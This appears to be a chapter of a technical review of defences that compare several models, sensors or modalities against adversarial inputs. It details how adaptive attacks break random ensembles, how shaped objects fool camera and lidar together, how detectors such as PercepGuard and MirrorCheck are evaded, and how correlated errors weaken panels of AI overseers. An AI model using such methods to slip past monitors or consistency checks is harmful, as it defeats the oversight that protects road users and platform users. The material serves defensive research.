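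### The claim of 55% and how it failed

Pinot and colleagues had argued a year earlier that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier, and proved it for two-class tasks in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. They trained network A with ordinary adversarial training, altered the training images to fool A, and trained network B on the altered images. Their mixture used A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. B was meant to resist attacks that fooled A, because it had trained on such attacks.

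On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 it had 40%, compared with 26%. Accuracy on clean images fell by two or three points. The attack looked like a fair adaptive test. It ran for 100 steps, and the attacker knew both networks and the exact probabilities, so it could compute the average loss without sampling error.

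Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the average loss was the problem. For linear classifiers, its gradient is a weighted sum of the classifiers' weight vectors, so the attack targets a blended classifier that the system never uses. Suppose two classifiers have weight vectors at right angles, and the input's distance to each decision boundary is 80% of the attacker's budget. A perturbation aimed halfway between the two directions moves the input towards each boundary by only 71% of the budget, so it fools neither classifier. Using the whole budget against one classifier would fool it, and the system would be wrong whenever it picked that one. If the two weight vectors point in opposite directions, the gradients can cancel and the attack may not move the input at all.

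Adding up losses makes sense against a unanimity rule, where the attacker has to fool every member. Against a random choice it is stricter than necessary, because fooling one member is already a partial success. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most. It estimates that network's nearest decision boundary and changes the input just enough to cross it. It keeps the change only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise, then moves on to the next network, and repeats the cycle many times.

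The table shows accuracy under attack for pairs that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained by the same method. The attack budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Images | Adversarial training alone | Random pair, average-loss attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
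| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the pair was less robust than its first network alone, and the best policy was to use that network every time. An earlier result on CIFAR-10 had been a warning sign. Ten random restarts should have made the average-loss attack stronger, but the pair's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts raised the average loss without causing more errors.

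Simple arithmetic could also have raised doubts about the original claim. Network B had no robustness of its own, so an attacker could fool it on any image. Network A had about 42% accuracy under attack, so an attacker could fool it on about 58% of images. Consider an attacker who targets A on those images and B on the remaining 42%. The system picks the targeted network with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the error rate is at least

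0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42% = 54.8%.

The mixture's accuracy could not have been higher than about 45%, ten points below the reported figure.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a random choice among three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains the members of an ensemble not to share weaknesses. Attacks transferred poorly between the three, with each keeping about 87% accuracy on images made to fool one of the others. But a random choice among them had only 14.88% accuracy under ARC at 8/255, compared with 43.36% under the average-loss attack.

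This result also matters for disagreement alarms. If no change could make all three networks wrong on a given image, the system would be wrong on that image at most two thirds of the time. To reach an error rate of 85%, ARC must have made all three wrong at once on at least 55% of the images. The networks may have given different wrong labels, so an alarm might still have caught some of these attacks. But low transfer between networks does not imply low joint vulnerability, because transfer is measured with attacks that ignore the other members, while ARC takes them into account.

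### When a random choice helps

A year after breaking the mixture, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two networks is better than using one. Write η₁ and η₂ for the networks' adversarial risks, meaning the share of inputs on which an attacker can make each one wrong. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either network but has no single change that fools both. A random choice beats both networks if and only if

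s > |η₁ − η₂|.

In that case a fair coin is the best way to choose, and the risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − s). Otherwise the designer should always use the more robust network. An uneven split such as 0.8 and 0.2 is never better than both of these options. The result holds for any networks and any fixed set of allowed changes, including small pixel changes and patches.

The proof sorts inputs by what the attacker can do to them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, networks A and B both read every unaltered input correctly. The last two columns compare a fair coin with a unanimity rule.

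| Share of inputs | What the attacker can do | Errors with a fair coin | Undetected errors under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fool A or B, but never both with one change | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | Fool both with one change | 30% | up to 30% |
| 10% | Fool B only | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | Fool neither | 0% | 0% |
| All | | 45% | up to 30% |

A's risk is 0.5 and B's is 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is smaller than s, which is 0.2, so the condition holds, and the coin's risk of 0.45 is lower than either network's. If s were 0.05 and the jointly vulnerable share were 0.45, the individual risks would not change, but the coin's risk would be 0.525, so using A alone would be better.

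The coin flip halves the errors that don't come from joint vulnerability, whereas the unanimity rule turns them all into alarms. Neither helps on the 30% of inputs where one change fools both networks, except that unanimity also catches an attack if the networks choose different wrong labels. The rate of undetected errors under unanimity can't exceed the risk of the better network, so adding a network can't raise it. The drawback, as before, is that the attacker could force alarms by fooling one network but not the other. This could happen on at least 30% of inputs, and possibly on as many as 60%.

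The coin's advantage is also less reliable than it looks from the figure of 0.45. On inputs where the attacker can fool only one network at a time, the system is right half the time by luck. An attacker who can send the same image five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and the failed attempts set off no alarm. Under unanimity, all five attempts would set off the alarm.

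For larger collections, Dbouk and Shanbhag number the networks from the most robust to the least and prove that the risk of any random choice is at least

min over k of ηₖ / k.

In the best case, no single change fools two of the first k networks, so each attack works only when the system happens to pick the one of the k that it fools. With risks of 0.5 and 0.6, the limit is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.6/2, which is 0.3. Reaching it would require that no change fools both networks, and an alarm would then have no undetected errors. The limit also implies that if the second network's risk is more than twice the first's, no random choice between the two can beat the first network alone.

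Choosing a network at random can never be less robust than always using the least robust network in the collection. Averaging the networks' scores does not guarantee this, because one very confident network can outweigh the others.

### BARRE

The theory implies that designers should keep every network robust and make it as rare as possible for one change to fool several at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a training method called BARRE to do both. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before it and trains on attacks against the whole random ensemble, including itself. BARRE periodically recalculates the best probabilities for choosing among the networks.

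They compared this with the much simpler method of applying ordinary adversarial training to several networks with different random starting weights, then choosing among them at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18.

| Network design | One network | Separately trained, random choice | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
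| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The gains over a single network are modest, at 3.4 to 5.4 points, and most of them come from having several networks. Training the networks with one another in mind adds 0.3 to 1.6 points.

In theory, if five ResNet-20 networks were each as robust as the first and no change fooled more than one of them, the risk would fall from 58% to under 12%. The ensemble misreads about 24% of clean images, so it could not actually get that low, but BARRE reduced the risk only to 53%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty of making s large to transfer.

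BARRE's clearest advantage is speed. With four members, it came within about 0.1 points of MRBoost's accuracy under attack while using a quarter of the computation. MRBoost is a leading method that runs all its members and adds up their scores. But Dbouk and Shanbhag say that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation, so a designer with enough computation to run four small networks might do as well with one large one. A disagreement alarm can't use BARRE's saving, because it has to run at least two networks on every image to compare them.

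## Whether separate sensors and modalities give independent evidence

With separate sensors, an attacker can't change every input by editing one file, as they can with different encoders or random copies of an image. A self-driving car may carry a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. To make all three report the same false object, an attacker has to interfere with visible light, radio waves and laser reflections at once, and make the false readings agree on the object's position and speed.

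### Counting altered sensors

Suppose three sensors each report whether the road ahead is clear, and each is always right unless an attacker alters it. Without an attack, their reports are identical. The size of an attack is the number of sensors it alters, regardless of how much it changes each one. If the system raises an alarm whenever the reports differ, an attacker must alter all three sensors to get a false report accepted. If the system follows the majority instead, it still gives the right answer when one sensor is altered, but gives the wrong answer when two are.

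This matches Tramèr's theorem and the earlier example of a bit sent three times. But three sensors can't both correct one change and detect two, because a system that overrules a single disagreeing sensor will also overrule the only unaltered sensor when the other two have been changed. Four sensors can correct one change (three against one) and raise an alarm after two (two against two). With only two sensors, a change to one produces a disagreement, but the system can't tell from the reports which sensor is wrong. A car could still brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. That protects it from an attacker who hides obstacles from one sensor, but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car by faking an obstacle.

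Real sensors also misreport ordinary scenes. If each sensor misreports 5% of them, independently of the others, three sensors will disagree in about 14% of them. Sensors can also check each other only on what they all measure. A lidar can confirm that a flat object stands beside the road, but it can't normally read the words on it, so it can't help when a sticker makes the camera mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

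### Matching camera and lidar

The basic check between a camera and a lidar uses two separate detectors. One draws a flat box around each object in the camera image, and the other draws a three-dimensional box around each group of laser points. The system projects the three-dimensional box onto the image, then divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system treats the boxes as the same object. An unmatched box can set off an alarm. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes this matching step for cars that detect objects separately with each sensor and then combine the results.

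A check that projects the lidar's box onto the camera image discards the box's distance. An attacker can therefore use false laser points to make an object appear nearer or farther along the camera's line of sight, and its box will still match the one in the image. Khan and colleagues cite "frustum attacks" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keep the camera and lidar consistent in this way. The attacker has to alter only the lidar data, because the check ignores any distance information the camera might provide.

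### Finding the odd source out

Many systems fuse features from their sensors without comparing the sensors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested what happens when an attacker alters only one of three sources. On the KITTI driving dataset, an ordinary fused model detected cars with an average precision of 93.5%. Altering only the camera image, with a perturbation budget of 16/256, cut this to 14.3%, and altering only the lidar data cut it to 1.6%. The two unaltered sources did not protect the model because it had never learned to discount an altered source. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, cite a similar result by Cheng and colleagues, who undermined a fused driving system by attacking only its camera.

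To prevent this, Yang and colleagues added an "odd-one-out" network, which uses the features from all three sources to estimate the probability that each source has been altered and the probability that none has. The model also combines the features in four ways, one using every source and the others each leaving out a different source. It weights these combinations by the corresponding probabilities, so a suspect source has little influence on the result. The researchers trained the new parts on attacks against the whole system and left the original feature extractors unchanged.

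With this defence, average precision for cars was 90.6% on clean scenes, 85.1% with an altered camera image and 87.8% with altered lidar data. The odd-one-out network can also detect altered inputs, and the table shows how well it did this on three tasks.

| Task | Sources | False alarms | Altered source correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting road users | Camera image, lidar, stereo depth | 3.8% | 93.5%, 98.2%, 98.0% |
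| Recognising actions in a kitchen | Video, motion, sound | 33.2% | 73.4%, 88.6%, 84.7% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | Sound, video, text | 5.2% | 95.3%, 91.2%, 86.4% |

The share of attacks that would trigger an alarm may be somewhat higher than the figures in the last column, since identifying the wrong source would also trigger one. On the driving task, the network evaluates each location in the scene separately, so 3.8% may not be the rate per frame.

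An alarm that goes off falsely on a third of clean kitchen clips would be unusable. Yang and colleagues explain that picture, motion and sound overlap less in these clips than the three sources in a driving scene do. For example, the sound of running water fits both washing a plate and filling a pan. A microphone has an advantage over a second speech recogniser working from the same recording, because it gives the attacker another signal to alter. But its audio can only conflict with the camera's images when an event has a distinctive sound.

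Detection also depends on what the system compares. When the network received the sources' final class scores instead of their features, false alarms on the kitchen task rose to 44.1%, and the network identified altered sound only 52.8% of the time. On the driving task, false alarms rose less, to 8.1%. Comparing class scores is simpler, but it discards detail that could reveal a mismatch.

The attacker in these tests knew the whole system, including the odd-one-out network. But the attacks on images and sound ran for only ten steps, and they tried to make the model answer wrongly, with no separate goal of avoiding detection. Ten steps were also too few to expose the weakness of adaptive diversity promotion. The detection rates could therefore be much lower against a stronger attack.

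The sources are also not fully independent, because the stereo depth map comes from camera images and the motion data in the kitchen task come from the video. The researchers altered each source digitally, one at a time, but a misleading pattern held in front of the cameras could corrupt two of the three sources together. The unaltered lidar might then appear to be the corrupted source. By the counting argument, these systems have two independent sensors, which is enough to detect a change to one but not to correct it. Yang and colleagues leave physical attacks and attacks on several sources to future work.

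### One object that misleads every sensor

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both main sensors of a self-driving car by changing an object's shape, which affects the camera image and the laser points together. This challenged the assumption that an attacker can't reach both sensors. Earlier attacks had made that seem hard. A sticker changes the colours in an image but barely affects the laser points, and nobody had shown that the lasers used against lidar could fool a camera's network. Combining the two attacks would also require precise timing.

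The researchers began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to each of the two sensors. They used the simulations to compute how moving each corner point of the model would affect the car's ability to detect the object, then moved the points to make detection fail. This is the joint objective from the sceptics' argument, applied to the cone's shape instead of pixel values. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

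The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time against the fusion systems in two open-source driving programs, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, in tests on three types of object with 100 recorded scenes for each. Objects made to fool one fusion system fooled others about 75% of the time. The researchers also printed the objects, and a real lidar failed to detect one printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, both sensors missed an object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. A simulated Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

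If both sensors report an empty road, comparing their outputs does not reveal the attack. This attack is harder than editing a photograph because the attacker needed full knowledge of the fusion system and a printed object in the right place. But it required only one object and no interference with the sensors.

A third sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Khan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. They also simulated an attack in which an infrared laser and false lidar signals together create an object that isn't there. Of the 48 studies they review, 41 attack the raw input and only six attack the fusion stage. Sixteen propose a defence based on several sensors, often without evidence that it would withstand a coordinated attack. Sensor fusion has therefore been tested less as a defence than its good reputation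 suggests.

### Appearance against motion

A system can also check whether an object moves like the thing it appears to be. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a detector that does this. An ordinary vision system labels and tracks each object in a video, producing a box with a position, height and width for every frame. A second network predicts the object's class from the boxes alone. If the two classes differ, PercepGuard raises an alarm. A car carrying a patch that makes it look like a person still has wide boxes and moves like a car.

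On real driving videos, PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of at most 5% and detected up to 99% of patch attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. An adaptive attacker who knows the detector's parameters has to make the patch change the shape of the bounding boxes as well as the label. Against such attackers, the detection rate fell to 85.6%.

Man and colleagues then also gave the second network the speed of the car carrying the camera and its speed relative to the object. The attacker might still produce tall, narrow boxes like a pedestrian's, but a real pedestrian can't keep pace with a car on a motorway. In simulated driving, the extra measurements raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99%. In physical tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as about 85%.

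The improvement from 85.6% to 99% is some of the best evidence that a separate channel helps against an informed attacker. The object's label and its track come from the same video, so one patch can influence both, but it has no effect on the car's speed sensor. An attacker could also try to falsify the speed reading, but that would require a different kind of access.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a competing defence, re-tested PercepGuard and measured an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The original figures of 99% detection and 5% false alarms would give a higher score, about 0.97, on a test set with equal numbers of clean and altered examples. The re-test used 147 attack sequences, which the researchers found difficult to construct, so the gap may partly reflect the test.

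The larger limitation is that some attacks don't change the object's class. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one that slightly shifts an object's bounding boxes so that the car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, and all 4 flags could have been ordinary false alarms. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard to detect false labels, so this result doesn't contradict their claims, but a car also needs protection from attacks like this one.

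For lidar, *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents a check that uses objects' earlier motion to predict where they should be, then compares the prediction with the new detections. It reports a 98% detection success rate and 91% recall for false cars. Such a check relies on spoofed objects moving implausibly, and later work shows that attackers can make them move plausibly.

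In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person. These drones keep their distance by keeping the person's box the same size in the camera image. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella to make the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone responds as though the person were moving away and flies closer, until somebody can catch it with a net. They designed the pattern so that the false boxes change consistently over time, and they report that the attack can get past the best existing consistency checks. The umbrella also worked on three commercial drones whose software they didn't have. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a fixed camouflage pattern to make an object seem to move when seen from a car. The pattern's effect depends on the viewing angle, so the camouflaged object's apparent position drifts smoothly as the car moves, which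 can make the car brake unnecessarily.

More cameras would help only against some of these attacks. *AD²* (2026) proposes a learned check for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. This is a sensible way to look for tampering that affects only one camera or one moment. But it may miss a patterned object in the overlapping area, because more than one camera sees the object and it remains in view across frames.

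### Turning a caption back into a picture

Many multimodal models receive a single picture and have no second sensor to check it against. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tries to get a second reading from the model's own description of the picture. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion draws a new picture from that description, and several encoders convert both pictures into feature vectors. The system measures the cosine similarity between each encoder's two vectors, averages the results and flags the input if the average is too low. If an attack makes the model describe a street as a market, the new picture will show a market and should not resemble the original.

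The main experiments used 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. With five fixed encoders, the system detected 89.1% of transferred attacks on the captioning model BLIP-2 and flagged 11.1% of clean images. On another model, Img2Prompt, it detected 78.2% of attacks refined through repeated queries and flagged about 22% of clean images.

Fares and colleagues also tested a plain disagreement alarm, which sends the image to five multimodal models and flags it if their answers diverge. It classified between 57% and 70% of images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and between 66% and 98% for the fixed version of MirrorCheck. The alarm was only a baseline, and careful tuning might improve it, but the result is discouraging for the simplest way of comparing multimodal models. Converting the answers back into pictures may help because two correct captions can use different words.

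A check that used only the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 failed badly with the captioning model UniDiffuser, catching 36.8% of transferred attacks and flagging 63.6% of clean images. The altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.807 to the pictures drawn from their false captions, compared with 0.750 between clean photographs and the pictures drawn from their true captions. This is probably because the attacker had used the same encoder to give each photograph the features of the false scene, so those features matched a picture of that scene. The same encoder worked normally with three other captioning models, so the problem probably arises when both the captioning model and the check depend on the encoder that the attacker used. Averaging over all five encoders raised detection to 87% and cut false alarms to 13%.

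To resist adaptive attackers, a second version picks the text-to-image model and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. The attacker knew all the possible encoders and averaged over the random choices. Detection accuracy ranged from 71% with one encoder and the most noise to 99% with ten encoders, but the test covered only ten image-target pairs.

Another adaptive test in the same work had much less reassuring results. When the attacker knew every encoder in use, accuracy was between 55% and 75% without noise in the weights, and between 50% and 85% with it. Fares and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures. Avoiding detection did make the attacks less precise, as the similarity between the model's caption and the attacker's target fell from 0.73 for an ordinary transferred attack to between 0.60 and 0.67.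 But the suspect photograph is on one side of the comparison and the caption on the other side is generated from it, so an attacker who edits the photograph can influence both.

### A certificate when every modality changes

In the counting example, an attacker can change some sensors completely and others not at all. Wang and colleagues instead consider an attacker who can change a limited part of every modality, such as a few video frames and a few audio samples. Their system repeatedly picks a random subset of each modality, runs the fused model on each combined subset and takes the most common answer.

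The certificate works because a subset that contains no altered element gives the same answer as before. Write q for the probability of drawing such a subset. An attack can then take at most a share 1 − q from the leading answer and add at most 1 − q to the runner-up. If the leading answer wins on a share p₁ of the subsets and the runner-up on p₂, the result can't change as long as

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − q),

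apart from a tiny correction for rounding. When the attacker can only modify elements, q is the product over the modalities of

C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

where modality i has nᵢ elements, the attacker changes rᵢ of them, the system keeps kᵢ, and C counts the possible selections.

One experiment recognised emotions in short clips with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples. The system kept a random subset of 5 frames and 1,000 audio samples. If the attacker changes eight frames and eight audio samples, the subset avoids the altered frames with probability 0.68 and the altered audio samples with probability 0.90. The probability of avoiding both, q, is therefore about 0.61, and the leading answer needs a lead of 0.78 to be certified. Wang and colleagues certified correct answers for more than 40% of clips against this attack. An earlier method that samples from all modalities as one pool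 certified none.

When the attacker could change ten of each, the certified share fell to zero. Certification then requires a lead of 0.93, but the system drew only 100 subsets. Even unanimous answers from those subsets would establish a lead of less than 0.87 at the required confidence level, so drawing more might extend the certificate.

These certificates cover the fused answer, but the same reasoning applies to an alarm. Suppose the correct answer wins on 95% of subsets and one wrong answer wins on the other 5%. Ignoring sampling error, the vote is safe against changes to nine video frames and nine audio samples. If the system accepts an answer only when it wins on at least 90% of subsets, the attacker must change at least 29 of each before the system accepts a wrong answer. However, the system also raises a false alarm on every clip whose correct answer wins on fewer than 90% of subsets.

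Neither version protects against an attacker who replaces the whole soundtrack, because every subset would then contain altered sound and q would be zero. Eight audio samples are only about 0.01% of the recording, so this kind of certificate is suited to attackers who can make a few isolated changes and doesn't protect against one who controls a microphone.

### When two channels count as separate

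Two channels provide independent evidence if an attacker cannot practically falsify both in a consistent way. They should measure the scene through different physics and be processed without a shared encoder, and no single attacker should have access to both. A different name or data format is not enough, as some of the pairs below show.

| Channels | Different physics? | Shared processing | How one attacker could reach both |
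|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and stereo depth | No | Depth comes from camera images | Put a pattern in view of the cameras |
| Camera and lidar | Partly, since both respond to shape | None before fusion | Place a specially shaped object on the road |
| Object's track and car's speed | Yes | None before the check | Alter the video and tamper with the speed sensor |
| Video and sound in an uploaded clip | Yes, during recording | Depends on the encoders | Edit the file |
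| Photograph and picture drawn from its caption | No | Sometimes the same encoder | Edit the photograph |

The uploaded clip shows how channels can lose their independence after the sensors have recorded the scene. A camera and a microphone in a room are separate, but anyone who can edit the finished recording can change both. Sensors in a car may share a clock, and delaying the data from one would make the system compare readings from different moments. A designer therefore has to trace each reading from the scene to the final comparison and look for any point where one person could change more than one of them.

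The designer can measure some of this by letting an attacker optimise one object, pattern or file against both channels and recording how often both report the same false thing. Cao and colleagues have in effect run this test on camera and lidar, and the pair failed. A video track combined with a speed sensor has done better so far, but the adaptive tests of that combination assumed that the attacker worked mainly through what the camera could see.

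## What a disagreement alarm is worth to someone overseeing the system

Every alarm described so far misses some attacks and goes off for some unaltered inputs. A content moderator, or a program that decides whether a car should act on a camera image, has to work with those errors. The alarm's value to them depends on how often an attack fools all the modules at once, how rare attacks are, what happens after an alarm, and how many times an attacker can try.

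### When two modules fail together

Suppose an attack fools one module with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. The probability that the same input fools both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. This is an identity, so it holds for any two modules on any set of inputs. The independence argument keeps only the product p₁p₂.

If attacks fool each of two modules 20% of the time, both modules would fail on 4% of attacks if their failures were independent, and on 12% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. The second module would still be useful at that correlation, since it would correctly read 40% of the attacks that fool the first, compared with 80% under independence. A negative correlation would be better than independence, and at −0.25 the two modules would never fail together.

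The alarm may do slightly better than the identity suggests, because two fooled modules can still give different wrong labels. Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of modules, because the highest possible correlation depends on the modules' failure rates. If two modules fail 10% and 40% of the time, they can fail together at most 10% of the time, which limits ρ to about 0.41. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore nearly the worst possible for that pair, but not for two modules with equal failure rates.

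### Measuring the correlation under attack

The correlation depends on the inputs as well as the modules. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show this for two programs that watch a computer network for intruders. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that program A misses a particular attack x, and Q_A its average over all the attacks that arrive. Then

P(both miss the next attack) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

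The formula assumes that programs A and B fail independently on each particular attack. Even then, if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and the two programs do not fail independently on the next unknown attack.

The table shows an invented example with three detectors and two types of attack.

| Attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses | A and B both miss | A and C both miss |
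|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Type 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Equal mix | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13% | 5% |

All three detectors have the same average miss rate on the equal mix, and multiplying these averages would predict a 9% miss rate for either pair. But attackers control the mix. If they switch to type 2, A and B together miss 25% of attacks, while A and C still miss only 5%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and choosing ones with complementary weaknesses.

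An adaptive attacker can also invent new types of attack. Testing each module against an attack designed for it doesn't reveal how the modules fail together, because each test uses different inputs and the identity applies to shared ones. Testing whether one module's attacks transfer to another does use shared inputs, but low transfer doesn't rule out an attack that fools all the modules at once, as with the DVERGE networks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that combining results from safeguards tested one at a time understated both how much the assembled system let through and how often it refused harmless requests.

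The tester should therefore attack the assembled system, including its threshold, and count how many misleading inputs pass without an alarm. That gives the miss rate directly, and the tester can then use the identity to work out how much of it comes from correlation.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that modules fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to be 95% confident that one module fails less than once in 1,000 tests. If two such modules failed independently, they would fail together less than once in a million tests. Confirming that directly would take about three million tests without a joint failure, and each test of an adversarial input detector is a separate attempt to optimise an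 attack.

### What happened with independently written software

Engineers had faced the same problem with multi-version programming, the method that inspired the comparison of speech recognisers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

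The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

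Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

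Taking a majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. One program was responsible for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better ones could outvote it. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but not the shared ones. Nearly a third of the possible trios still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each, almost exactly the size of the main cluster of shared failures.

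The programmers in these experiments made the same mistakes without anyone trying to cause them. Littlewood and Strigini apply the lesson to security, where an attacker is actively looking for weaknesses that the components share. They describe three ways designers can seek diversity: keep the components separate and hope their weaknesses differ, force them to use different methods, or choose each one to be strong where the others are weak. Pairing an ordinary encoder with an adversarially trained one is an example of the third.

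### AI models increasingly make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 suggest that asking models from several companies is becoming a less effective way for an overseer to get independent opinions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the answers of 130 language models overlap beyond what the models' accuracy would explain. They compared each model only with similarly capable models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

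Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

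The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To summarise this, they estimate how many independent judges k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For these three, the answer is about 1.4. Pairs of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence. But the small models were right only 66% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the frontier models, so a typical mixed pair must disagree on at least 23% of the comparisons.

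Correlated errors weaken a disagreement alarm less than they weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that accepted only unanimous answers would accept a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions.

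The drawback of a disagreement alarm is that it goes off often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 examples included many on which people disagree. All nine models agreed on 319 examples and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right on 99.99%. If only unanimous answers were accepted without review, about 29 errors would get through, compared with 282 for the best single model. But somebody would have to review the other 681 examples, 428 of which the best model had already judged correctly.

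None of these studies involved an attacker, so their correlations can't be used as ρ for an alarm that detects adversarial images. But the studies do weaken the usual argument that models are independent because they come from different companies.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, ten of which are attacks, and compares three modules that each misread 1% of the unaltered inputs. If the modules all misread different inputs, their disagreements cause about 30,000 false alarms. If their errors are independent, the number is about 29,700. It is lower if the modules tend to make the same mistakes on unaltered inputs, because a mistake that all three share causes no disagreement.

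Even if the system detects all ten attacks, only about one alarm in 3,000 is real. The general formula is

P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the share of attacks detected and f is the false alarm rate. Here π is 0.00001 and f is about 0.03. Improving d from 70% to 100% raises the share of real alarms only from 0.023% to 0.033%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and few of the detectors in earlier sections come anywhere near that.

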